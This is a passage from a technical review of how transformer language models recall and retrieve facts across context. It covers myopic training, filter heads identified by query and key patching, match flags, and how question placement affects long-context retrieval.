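Wu and colleagues separate the two by changing how the model learns. Training computes a loss ℓⱼ at every position j, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token there. It then adjusts the weights according to the gradient of the total loss L. If ∇ᵢ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights as the model uses them at position i, the total is

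∇L = Σᵢ ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ>ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The first sum covers the effect of each position's computation on its own prediction. The second covers its effect on later predictions, which occurs only through attention. Suppose a training text mentions the opera house and, a page later, the name Dresden. If the model predicts "Dresden" poorly, the second sum shifts the weights towards storing more helpful information at the "opera house" tokens. Myopic training leaves this sum out. Later positions can still attend to those tokens and use the information there, but training doesn't adjust the weights to make it more useful to them. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus an ordinary model's loss, and it measures how much pre-caching improves prediction.

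Wu and colleagues count the key and value weights applied to an earlier vector as part of the later position's computation, so myopic training still updates these weights. A myopic model can therefore learn to produce keys that pick out a city if the city is in the residual stream for some other reason. The method is thus well suited to studying why the residual stream would contain Dresden at all.

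In the task with sums of sines, probes confirm that ordinary training produces pre-caching. After the first layer, the vector at each position encodes the sine of its own input but not of any earlier input. After the second, it also encodes the sines of the ten preceding inputs. The myopic networks seem to perform a crude version of the whole calculation at the end.

In ordinary language, pre-caching made far less difference. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch in several ways:

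| Training | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Keys and values of earlier tokens set to zero | 5.33 |
| Next-token prediction only, using vectors stored by the ordinary model | 3.26 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 compared with the model that can't use them. The myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94 per cent, even though it wasn't trained to prepare its vectors for later tokens. In the last row, a model that doesn't have to prepare anything for later tokens improves by only 0.02, so GPT-2 gives up little accuracy on its current prediction to help with later ones.

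In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap grew with model size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started these runs from models that had already been through ordinary training, because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The gap may therefore be too large if myopic training disrupted what the models had already learned, or too small if prepared features survived it. All the training sequences for both GPT-2 and Pythia were only 64 tokens long. The myopic GPT-2 was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text and fell behind as more text accumulated, so preparation could well help more in long documents, where a question may come thousands of tokens after the passage.

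Rofin and colleagues found a much wider gap when they trained tiny models on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. The two results are hard to compare because Rofin and colleagues' method restricts training more than Wu and colleagues' did. As they describe it, the correction stops at the keys and values, so the weights that produce them don't learn from later use either. Even so, probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not depend on pre-caching.

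Rofin and colleagues' experiment with the board game Othello is more relevant to facts the text hasn't asked for. A model trained to predict legal moves has no immediate use for squares that don't affect the next move, yet probes could recover the state of those squares better than chance, though less reliably than that of the useful ones. They retrained the model and traced which part of the gradient had produced each feature. For the squares with no immediate use, the influence of the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching had a small positive influence, and circuit sharing, the reuse of the same weights at every position, had a larger one. By analogy, a model might represent a landmark's city wherever the landmark is mentioned, but less reliably where the city doesn't help predict the next word.

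Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B, a trained language model from Google, by removing one feature at a time and comparing the effects on the next token and on later ones. The features that mattered most for later tokens contributed less to predicting the next few words than those that mattered mainly for the immediate token. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the evidence only concerns words up to about five tokens ahead, which is different from the case of a city that becomes relevant only when somebody asks about it.

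If the same vector is used both to predict the next word and to store information for later, the two jobs may also interfere with each other. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave each token a second position that makes the prediction, while the first stores information for later. Beyond a window of 64 tokens, the model can attend only to the storage positions. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Part of the gain comes from extra computation. A control model with the same extra step, but with both jobs at one position, had a loss 0.019 to 0.021 higher than the separated model at every size. Separation itself therefore appears to help by about the same amount whatever the model's size, and the growth in the gain comes from the extra step. In a standard transformer, then,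 a landmark's city has to share a vector with the information used to predict the next word, which raises the loss slightly.

### From a readable city to a usable key

The model has to get from a subject to its attribute in the sentences about Beats Music, but from an attribute to the relevant passage in the Dresden question. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a head can find the subject by its name or its place in the sentence, so Apple only has to be in the value, which is what the head copies. On the reading-time account, the head needs Dresden in the key to find Yuki.

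A head's key and value weights are separate, so its key can carry information that its value lacks, and vice versa. In the GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 1,600 entries and each key has 64, so a key leaves out most of what the stream contains. If a head's key weights ignore the directions that encode cities, a probe will still find Dresden in the stream, but the head's key will encode only a building, or only a noun.

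Geva and colleagues showed that enrichment matters by feeding early, unenriched versions of the subject's vectors into the attention of later layers. The share of sentences in which attention extracted the right answer fell by up to half. But the swap changed the input to both keys and values, so the heads may have failed to find the subject, or what they copied may have lacked the attributes. Separating these possibilities requires causal tests that change the keys alone.

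The heads may also supply some of the missing knowledge. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output weights already paired a token of the subject with the answer. Such a head can turn "Beats" into "Apple" even if no earlier layer has retrieved the owner. This resembles the matching account, except that the pairing is in the weights that determine what the head writes. In the experiments by Hochman and colleagues, when a name's vector at layer 9 is enough for the right answer, the vector may therefore contain the answer, or only enough about the person for later heads to supply it.

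A model can also recall a city too late for later tokens to use it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, but only for tokens up to a chosen point, and measured what changed at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half had clear effects, while skipping one in the second half had hardly any, apart from a few layers at the very top. If reading a passage works the same way, a city added to the opera house's representation after the midpoint comes too late for most of the heads that could use it. The test used ten school mathematics problems, which rarely require facts about places, so the cutoff could be different for landmarks. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts are ready by the early-to-middle layers, which suggests that models would often recall the cities of well-known landmarks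 in time, although in some two-hop questions recall finishes too late.

Recall can also be late because the model identifies the subject late. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds that every language model it tests recalls facts both in early layers at the name's tokens and in later layers at the last token. When a picture replaces the name, the LLaVA-style models it tests, which add image input to an existing language model, use only the later site. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still use both. If a passage describes the opera house without naming it, the model might likewise identify the building too late for early-layer recall and recall the city at the question instead.

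Even if the city is added to the key in time, the model may not use it, because a query has to match it. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recall attributes at the relation and at the last token as well as at the subject. A model whose representation of the opera house includes Dresden could therefore still find Yuki by recalling the building at the question's tokens.

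## Finding an item when the question comes after the list

To test the three accounts causally, an experimenter has to change queries and keys separately. Sen Sharma and colleagues do this with short lists followed by a question. In one prompt, they list the Cabo San Lucas Arch, the Plaza de Armas Cusco and Mont Saint-Michel, then ask which landmark is in Peru. The list doesn't include any countries, so the model has to supply the link between landmark and place, as in the Dresden question. Llama 3.3 70B answered all 1,024 landmark questions correctly, although it scored only 56.2 on NoLiMa's one-hop questions at 32,000 tokens. Short lists therefore let the researchers study the link where the model reliably makes it.

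Sen Sharma and colleagues borrow the word "filter" from programming, where filtering a collection means applying a yes-or-no test to each item and keeping those that pass. In slides for a 2026 conference, they describe two stages. The model enriches each item independently as it reads the list, then filters the items "lazily when needed", once it knows the question. This is a version of the reading-time account. They take the enrichment stage mostly from earlier work, including that of Geva and colleagues, and their own experiments focus on filtering.

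### Moving a query from one prompt to another

The basic experiment uses two prompts with different lists and criteria. Suppose the source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone and asks for the vehicle. The two lists must share no items, and the destination list must include something that meets the source criterion, here the peach.

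The researchers run the model on the source prompt and save the query that a given head computes at the last token, the colon after "Answer". They then run the destination prompt, where the same head attends to the scooter. Finally, they run the destination prompt again, replacing the head's query with the saved one. The keys and values in the list stay the same, but the head now attends to the peach.

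To find a set of heads to patch together, the researchers give every head h in the model a mask value m_h and set its query to

q_h = m_h q_h(source) + (1 − m_h) q_h(destination)

A head with m_h = 1 gets the source query, and a head with m_h = 0 keeps its own. The mask values are learned by minimising

L = −z(target) + mean of z(other items) + λ Σ |m_h|

Here z is an item's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The first two terms favour masks that make the model choose the peach over the rest of the list. The last term adds a penalty for each head included, so that only useful heads remain. With λ = 0.02 and 1,024 examples about categories of objects, the procedure selected 79 heads, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, mostly in the middle of the model's 80 layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues call them filter heads. One head in layer 35 raised the target's logit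 by 3.5 when patched alone, and the next strongest raised it by 1.4. Many of the others had almost no effect on their own.

The mask selects heads by their effect on the answer, not by where they attend. However, the researchers found that the selected heads together attend to the items that meet the criterion.

To measure the effect, the researchers patch all the selected heads and check whether the target becomes the most probable item in the destination list. The causality score is the fraction of prompt pairs in which it does. This is a demanding test, because the peach has to become more probable than the scooter even though the question in the prompt is still about a vehicle. The researchers use only examples that the model answers correctly without patching. They patch the last two tokens, since the model may start filtering before it reaches the colon. They also average the query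 over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions, because a single query carries some information about the answer's position in the list. This raises the scores by 7 to 10 points.

### Which criteria the queries carry

The researchers chose the filter heads using questions about objects, then tested those heads on other kinds of question. They did the same in Google's Gemma 2 27B.

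| What the question asks about | Llama 3.3 70B: causality score | Llama 3.3 70B: rise in target's logit | Gemma 2 27B: causality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of object | 0.863 | 9.03 | 0.824 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 7.33 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 7.02 | 0.410 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 5.04 | 0.305 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.65 | 0.018 |

Patching 79 random heads in Llama gave a score of 0.00 on the object questions, so the high scores depend on the choice of heads. Patching 79 token induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next, also gave 0.00. The model therefore seems to use different heads for loose matches in meaning than for literal repetition. The near-zero score for rhyme indicates that the filter heads compare meanings and that the model finds rhyming words some other way.

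The landmark result is the closest to the Dresden question. In 295 of 512 cases, moving the queries alone made Llama choose the landmark in the country named by the other prompt. In the other 217 it did not, even though the model had learned the countries.

The names' length or obscurity can't fully explain why some scores are low. Questions about profession and nationality both use lists of well-known people, and Llama answers both correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, yet the score is 0.836 for profession and 0.504 for nationality. A name's representation may contain the profession more clearly than the nationality. Text about Clint Eastwood presumably mentions acting more often than his nationality, so training a model to predict that text could make it more likely to recall the profession early. The same would apply to a landmark if its type were more prominent than its country.

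Another possible explanation is how the researchers chose the heads. Heads that respond to fruits and vehicles may specialise in what kind of thing something is. "Actor" is a kind of person, while "in Peru" is a relation to a place, and other heads may handle such relations. If so, patching the 79 heads would replace only part of the original landmark question. The logits fit this explanation fairly well. The patch raised the target landmark's logit by 7.02, almost as much as it raised the target person's logit for professions, but the model chose the target landmark much less often than the target person. The patched heads may usually have found the right landmark while unpatched heads kept supporting the old answer. Averages can hide a lot of variation, though, and choosing a new set of heads with landmark questions would be a better test.

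### Whether the query contains an answer

The saved query might contain the source prompt's answer instead of its criterion. If the fruit in the source list were a plum, a query containing "plum" would match an apple better than a watch because plums resemble apples. To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source lists with no valid answer. The score was still 0.80, or 410 of 512, so the query contains something the model derived from the question itself.

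The query could still represent a set of examples. On the question-time account, the model might retrieve typical fruits when it processes the word "fruit" and put a blend of them in the query, which wouldn't require any fruit in the source list. The researchers also added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle", and the sum selected an item of either kind in 334 of 512 cases. A sum of two blends could produce the same result.

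For fruits, a query containing the category may work about as well as one containing a blend of its members, since what the members share is roughly the category. The difference matters more for landmarks. A query containing "Peru" should find any landmark that the model has linked to Peru, while a query containing recalled landmarks should do best with famous ones such as Machu Picchu. The test with no valid answer used objects, so it doesn't show which kind of query the model uses for landmarks. Comparing the scores for famous and obscure landmarks would help, provided the model knew the countries of both.

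The queries also transfer between languages. In Gemma, the scores ranged from 0.760 to 0.852 when the source and destination prompts were in any combination of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. A query saved from an English question can select an item from a Thai list, so what the query and key have in common isn't the spelling of a word.

### What happens without the filter heads

When the researchers ablated the 79 filter heads by letting them attend only to the marker at the start of the text, Llama's accuracy on object questions fell from 100 per cent to 22.5 per cent. Ablating 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6 per cent.

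The damage varied by task. For multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, ablating the 45 heads chosen for that task left accuracy at 0.4 per cent. Guessing among the letters would score far higher, so the ablation must have disrupted more than the choice of item. When the question was how many vehicles the list contained, accuracy was still 89.8 per cent after the researchers ablated the 64 heads chosen for counting. When the question was whether the list contained a kitchen appliance, accuracy was 98.6 per cent after they ablated the 21 heads chosen for that task.

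Picking out a toaster as the kitchen appliance in a list and confirming that the list contains a kitchen appliance both require linking "toaster" to that category. The model can evidently make this link without the heads found by query patching. The large drop for object selection therefore shows that filter heads are important for that task, but not that every association between a question and earlier text passes through them. The ablation was done on questions about objects, so it is unclear how much landmark questions depend on the same 79 heads.

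### Swapping the keys

Query patching does not show what the heads match the query against. To find out, the researchers chose the target and a second item in the destination prompt that met neither prompt's criterion. They patched in the source query as before and also swapped the two items' keys in the filter heads. In the example, the query is for a fruit, and the peach and the watch have each other's keys.

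If the keys determine which item the heads select, the model should now answer "watch". The values had stayed in place, so a head that attended to the peach's key, now at the watch's position, would copy information about the watch. The model chose the second item in 432 of 552 cases, a score of 0.783.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that queries encode what to look for and keys encode the items' meaning. The two experiments together support this. Changing the query while the keys stay fixed changes which item the model selects, so the query must contain information about the criterion. If the keys are exchanged instead, the same query selects an item that doesn't meet the criterion, so the keys must contain whatever makes an item match.

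But exchanging whole keys can't show whether the peach's key contains "fruit" or only "peach" in a form that the "fruit" query matches. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) come closer to distinguishing these possibilities in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They exchange only the part of the keys that encodes categories, and some, but not all, of the attention moves.

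The choice of items also limits what can be inferred. For simplicity, the researchers swapped only objects with single-token names. The input vector for "peach" probably already resembles those for other fruits before any layer processes it, so the model may not have to recall anything. "Plaza de Armas Cusco" takes several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can recall the country. The researchers didn't swap the keys of landmarks, so the score of 0.783 is not evidence that a landmark's key contains its country.

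### A prefix that encourages recall

Sen Sharma and colleagues have some evidence about landmarks from another experiment, in which they put an instruction before the list. The instruction for landmarks is "Recall which country these landmarks are located in", and the one for people is to recall their nationality. Neither instruction names a particular country, so the model has information about what kind of fact will matter but not about which item will be the answer.

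| Question | Llama 3.3 70B | With prefix | Gemma 2 27B | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.404 |

In Llama, the prefix raised the causality score by 9 points for landmarks and 12 for nationalities. With 512 examples per condition, chance would rarely produce gains that large. In Gemma, the prefix raised the score by about 10 points for nationalities but only 4.5 for landmarks. If the Gemma scores also come from 512 examples, as most scores in the paper do, the landmark gain could be due to chance.

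The researchers see the result as further evidence that filter heads work better when the items' representations already contain the relevant facts. This fits the reading-time account. Because the prefix comes before the landmarks, the model can recall their countries more fully as it reads them. The keys then contain more for a "Peru" query to match. On this interpretation, the model recalls some of the countries without being prompted to, but less fully than it could.

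But the prefix also comes before the question, so it can affect what the model computes there. It may prepare the model to treat "Peru" as the location of a landmark and produce a better query. It could also make the model rely more on the filter heads and less on other routes, which would raise the score even if the keys stayed the same. To isolate the effect on the keys, an experimenter could copy only the landmarks' keys from a run with the prefix into a run without it. If the score rose by the same 9 points, the improvement would have to come from how the model processed the list.

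Even then, the landmark score with the prefix would be well below the 0.863 for objects. Llama answers the landmark questions perfectly without a prefix, so incomplete recall in these keys evidently does not stop it from finding the answer. Either the keys contain enough information for an ordinary search but not enough for a patched query to override the original question, or the model links the country to the landmark in another way.

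NoLiMa's texts also contain no such instruction, so the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House without any indication that cities will matter. The scores without the prefix are therefore the better guide to that case. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the prefix shows that recall without a hint is incomplete.

### Could the key contain only the item's identity?

Under the matching account, the residual stream at "Plaza de Armas Cusco" needs to contain only the plaza's identity. The head's key weights turn that identity into a key that matches a query for Peru. Query patching and key swapping would then give the same results as they would if earlier layers had recalled the country.

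Such weights can exist. If the vectors for a set of landmarks are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix will map each vector to any chosen key. A residual stream with thousands of entries can contain thousands of linearly independent vectors. The weights could therefore group landmarks by country even if the landmarks' own vectors did not.

Models store some facts in the weights of attention heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in the smallest GPT-2 model that can map a country's name to its capital. The head's value and output weights produce some capitals from the input vector for the country's name alone, before any layer has added facts to it. In the larger GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues studied, such pairings were spread over 150 heads, and the heads that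 appeared most often encoded hundreds of them. These findings make it more plausible that query and key weights store similar pairings, though they don't show that they do.

Items the model has never seen can test the identity explanation, because the weights can't have stored a pairing for each one. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three small models lists of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence to label. When they replaced one listed sentence with one of the opposite class, the model's preference for the right label fell by 2.87 nats, a factor of about 18 in the odds. Patching only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop.

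As a control, replacing a sentence with a different one of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats, so the preference depended on the class rather than the particular sentence. Heads in the middle layers had written the class into the vector at the label token, and heads in later layers used it to find the right label. This is strong evidence that a model can work out a property while reading, store it in a key and later search for it.

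A model's ability to tell praise from complaint is weaker evidence about landmarks, because that task doesn't require recalling a fact about a named thing. The earlier lines of the prompt also give the model a hint about which property matters, much as the prefix about countries does.

Sentences with factual errors are closer to the case of recalled knowledge. On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe prompts that list several statements and then ask which are false. The filter heads attend to the last tokens of the false statements. In one example, a passage about the film *E.T.* includes the claim that Christopher Nolan directed it. No single word in that sentence is false, so the heads' weights could not pick it out by word identity alone. The model may have detected the conflict with its stored knowledge while processing the sentence and saved the result at the end of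 it. But the researchers show only a few such examples and report where the heads attend, without patching keys or queries.

A method from the same paper could test landmarks more directly. The researchers take a filter head's query for each category, multiply an object's vector by the head's key weights, and assign the object to the category whose query gives the highest score. They report good accuracy on 238 objects in 16 categories. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method needs no training and reads only information that the head can use. An experimenter could apply it to landmarks and countries, using the residual stream after each layer. It would favour matching if the method worked as soon as the model had assembled a landmark's name, before later layers had added the country, and recall at reading time if the method began to work only when the country became readable.

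### From a short list to a long text

Filter heads also exist in smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.826 and 0.856 for objects, but both scored only 0.492 for landmarks, even with the prefix. In all four models, queries for kinds of object transfer well, and better than queries for the countries of landmarks.

Llama's score for objects stays close to 0.8 with seven other items in the list, but a list of eight items is only a limited test of search. A key that contains the country only weakly could be enough to find the right landmark among three, but not among 32,000 tokens. The same mechanism could therefore produce both the perfect accuracy on short lists and the low NoLiMa scores.

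In a list question, the item the model has to find is also the answer. Once a filter head attends to the plaza in Cusco, it can copy the plaza's name. In the Dresden question, the model has to find the opera house but answer "Yuki", so it also has to connect the building to the person. A list of bare names doesn't test that step.

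## Finding an item when the question comes before the list

In the experiments on filter heads, Llama received each list before the question. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which a prompt opens with "Which one is a fruit in this list?" and then gives the options. The reversal hardly affects accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.32 per cent of 1,024 object questions correctly in either order, and the three other models stayed between 98.4 and 99.6 per cent.

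Query patching, however, almost stops working. When both prompts put the question first, moving the filter heads' queries from one to the other has a causality score near zero in Llama. The scores for Gemma 2 27B cover all four combinations:

| Source of the query | Into a question-last prompt | Into a question-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

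In the top row, the queries all come from prompts where patching normally works. They have half the effect when the destination prompt puts its question first, so something in that prompt keeps the model on its original answer. In the left column, the queries differ but the kind of destination prompt stays the same. A query from a question-first prompt has much less effect there, which suggests that it contains less of the criterion.

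### Match flags

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model checks whether each item fits the question as it processes the list. If the question has already asked for a fruit, the tokens of "peach" can attend to it, and the model can add what the researchers call an is_match flag to the residual stream at those tokens. At the end of the prompt, the model only has to find the flagged item. Patching would then fail because the final query in both prompts matches the flag, so swapping the queries changes nothing.

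Two more terms borrowed from programming describe the contrast. Eager evaluation computes a result as soon as its inputs are available, while lazy evaluation waits until something needs the result. Flagging items during reading is eager, and filtering them once the question arrives is lazy. When the question comes last, the model can only filter lazily, because causal masking prevents it from using the question while processing the items.

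To test for flags, the researchers tried to remove them. For each item in the list, such as "peach", they ran the model on a neutral text that contains the word but no question about it, and saved the residual stream at that word in every layer. They then ran the original prompt with the saved vectors in place of its own at each item. The saved vectors can't encode whether an item fits the question, because the neutral text doesn't include the question. Accuracy fell to 46.09 per cent when the question came before the list, but was still 96.06 per cent when it came after.

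The second figure is also the control for the first. The large drop occurs only in the order where the original vectors could have contained a verdict. If vectors from another text harmed the model just because they don't belong in the prompt, the drop should be similar in both orders.

Even so, 46 per cent is well above chance, which is about 20 per cent for the lists of four to six items in the paper's examples. The model may fall back on lazy filtering when it finds no flags. It may also store part of the result of checking an item at the comma after it. That comma can attend to both the item and the question, and the replacement did not change it.

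In the second test, Sen Sharma and colleagues planted a flag on a wrong item. In their example, the list is a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. The researchers replace the monkey's vectors with ones from a prompt that has the same list but asks for an animal. They replace every other item's vectors with ones from prompts in which that item is a wrong answer, so only the monkey should now have a flag.

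They combine this with a second patch at the last two tokens, copying in the residual stream from a prompt that asks for the fruit, one layer at a time. When the question comes first and the second patch is in an early or middle layer, the model chooses the monkey, which is neither a vehicle nor a fruit. Without the planted flag, the truck is the top answer at those layers, so planting the flag nearly swaps the results for the monkey and the truck. When the question comes last, planting the flag has almost no effect.

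The result also indicates that the flag works across categories. The model chooses the monkey even in a prompt about vehicles or fruit, so the monkey's vectors must contain something that the final search can match in any category, such as a general mark for a right answer. If a question about animals only made the model represent "animal" more strongly at "monkey", that would not help the monkey in those prompts.

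### What the model computes without a question

The 96.06 per cent figure is more relevant to the Dresden question than the drop to 46 per cent, because NoLiMa also puts its question last. When the question comes last, a vector the model computed for "peach" in an unrelated text works nearly as well as one from the list. The model therefore appears to process each item independently of the surrounding prompt, which supports Sen Sharma and colleagues' view that the model enriches items first and filters them afterwards.

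Vectors from the neutral text also worked, so whatever lets "peach" match a query for fruit is evidently present even when nothing suggests that a question will follow. This removes a possible objection to using lists as evidence about ordinary reading. The word "Options" suggests a coming question about the items, and the model might prepare them for it in a way that it would not prepare nouns in a novel.

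Accuracy could stay high after the replacement under all three accounts, because the neutral vectors could contain the category "fruit" or only the peach's identity. The test rules out only the idea that the items need information from the rest of the prompt.

The replacement experiment also covers objects, not landmarks. The prefix instructing the model to recall each landmark's country made query patching more successful, perhaps because it changed how the model processed the names. The two findings are compatible, since an ordinary question-last prompt gives no such hint. Repeating the replacement with landmarks would test whether the model can still find the one in Peru after processing every name in a text with no hint about countries.

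The same replacement would be harder to interpret in a NoLiMa text, where the vectors at the landmark's tokens can also encode Yuki's name. Replacing them with vectors from a neutral text about the building would remove that name, so a model that then failed might still have found the building and lost only the link to Yuki.

### Both routes at once

Flags do not replace lazy filtering altogether. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched queries from question-first prompts into question-last ones, Llama's causality score was 0.398, compared with 0.863 when both prompts put the question last. The destination prompt has no flags to find, so the patched queries must still contain some of the criterion, which the model apparently encodes for a lazy search even when it could rely on flags.

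Patching the whole residual stream at the last two tokens gave similar results. In both orders, patching in layers 30 to 55, where most filter heads are, raised the logit of the item that fits the other prompt's question. That item became the top choice about 70 per cent of the time when the question came last, but on average it never overtook the original answer when the question came first. After layer 60, the patch carried over the other prompt's finished answer.

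The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues against flags as the main mechanism. Flags can't work for some questions even when the question comes first. For example, a model choosing the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors can't judge the first hand until it has read the second. The post also compares the attention heads that contribute most directly to the answer in question-first and options-first prompts. It finds nearly identical sets of heads in three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a type of question, each with at least 90 per cent accuracy in both orders. Since a model can't use flags when the options come first, the post infers that it doesn't mainly use them when the question comes first either.

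That inference is weaker than the evidence from planted flags. The heads that write the letter of the chosen option may do the same job however the model found the option, and a measure of direct contributions misses earlier heads that act through other components. The post acknowledges both possibilities. It also tests lettered options, where the model's final step is to copy a label. Its results are a good reason not to assume that every question-first task depends on flags, but they don't overturn the causal result for lists of objects.

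### A flag is different from a recalled attribute

A model can use a recalled attribute, such as the opera house's city, to answer many later questions, but a match flag applies only to the question it was set for. If the question changes from Dresden to Vienna, the opera house is still in Dresden, but it should no longer be flagged. So evidence that a model stores flags doesn't show that it recalls a landmark's city in advance.

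Putting the question first also swaps the sources of the query and the key. To flag the opera house in a text that follows the question "Which character has been to Dresden?", a head at the landmark's tokens has to attend back to the question, so the query comes from the passage and the key from the question. The three accounts still apply with these roles swapped. The model could recall Dresden at the landmark before attending back, recall landmarks while reading the question, or connect the two through the head's weights. The flag alone doesn't show which of these produced it.

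The position of the question also affects how to interpret probe results. If a probe detects "Dresden" at the tokens for the opera house in a question-first prompt, attention may have copied the word from the question. In a question-last prompt, that information would have to come from the passage and the model's own knowledge.

### Question placement in longer texts

Putting the question before a long document might help if models can judge text as they read it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an early test of placing the question both before and after the text, had mixed results. In one task, models received lists of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to give the partner of one of them. The worst score was 45.6 per cent when the request came only at the end, but every model was nearly perfect when it also came before the list. Repeating the question hardly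 helped when models had to answer it from a set of documents. Accuracy rose slightly when the relevant document came first and otherwise fell slightly.

Match flags would explain the gain on identifiers, though Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computation. When the model reaches the requested identifier in the list, it can recognise the exact repetition and mark the place. Deciding whether a document answers a question takes more than spotting a repetition, and even a correct flag wouldn't help a model that has trouble using the document afterwards.

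More recent studies mostly favour putting the question last. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice reading comprehension. They compared prompts that give the passage first with prompts that give it after the question and options, and then intervened in both:

| Prompt | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26 |
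| Same order, options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.46 |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54 |
| Same order, option vectors copied from the passage-first prompt | 60.49 |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.76 |

Ok and Lee attribute the 14.72-point gap between passage-first and options-first prompts to causal masking, which keeps information from the passage out of the vectors for any options that precede it. The model then has to make the whole comparison at the end, and its accuracy is about the same as without the passage. Models that attend in both directions, such as BERT, show almost no gap. Copying vectors from the passage-first prompt into the options-first prompt recovers 6 points, and repeating the options after the passage recovers 8. Blocking attention from the options to the passage gives less clear evidence, because it lowers accuracy to 12 points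 below that of the options-first prompt and so must do additional damage.

These results fit eager evaluation, although putting the question first hurts here and makes no difference in Sen Sharma and colleagues' lists. In both cases, the model can judge a piece of text only if it has already read the information needed to judge it. It can judge an option that follows the passage and the question, just as it can judge "peach" after a request for a fruit. Ok and Lee move the options together with the question, so the lower accuracy may come mostly from judging the options too late, and it doesn't show that seeing the question early is harmful in itself.

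*LongReason* (2025) changes only the position of the final question in reasoning problems with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of context. Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well with the question at the end but struggled with it at the beginning. GPT-4o did about equally well in both orders when the text was short, but its performance with the question first declined markedly as the text grew. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) recommends putting the question at the end because models seem to lose track of it while reading long irrelevant material. The largest drop came from placing an unrelated chat history after the question, but this was a failure to identify which request to answer rather than to find a passage, since the models tended to respond to the last message instead.

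One contrary result comes from *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025), which has a model tag relevant lines before it answers. On a task about people picking up and moving objects, GPT-4o mini got its best score at 64,000 tokens when the question came first, with 11 correct answers out of 25 (0.44). On a counting task at the same length, the three prompt orders differed by only one answer. Seeing the question early could well help the model tag relevant lines, but these samples are too small to establish that.

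Dilution may explain why eager evaluation becomes less reliable in long texts. To flag a passage 60,000 tokens after the question, the model needs the passage's tokens to attend to the question among everything that came before. The last token then has to attend to the flag, and often to the question as well, across the same distance. Repeating the question at the end puts a copy close to the last token, but tokens in the middle of the text still have to attend all the way back to the first copy.

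## Splitting an attention score into its query and key parts

Exchanging whole keys, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did, can't separate a landmark's city from its identity. Other methods break the attention score into smaller parts. Suppose the residual stream at the question is the sum of a part for Dresden, D_q, and a part for the opera house, B_q, and the stream at the passage is likewise the sum of D_p and B_p. Leaving out the scaling by √d, the score is then

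x_q · M x_p = D_q · M D_p + B_q · M B_p + D_q · M B_p + B_q · M D_p

On the reading-time account, the first term should be large, because both sides contain the city. On the question-time account, the second term should be large, because both sides contain the building. On the matching account, the third term should be large, because the question contributes only the city and the passage contributes only the building. None of the accounts requires the fourth term to be large.

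### Pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, carry out an expansion of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They get the parts from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers call these directions features and label each one by the text that activates it, such as text about bananas. If the query side has features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key side has features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score is

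x_q · M x_p = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · M gⱼ) + remainder

The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations of features raised or lowered the score.

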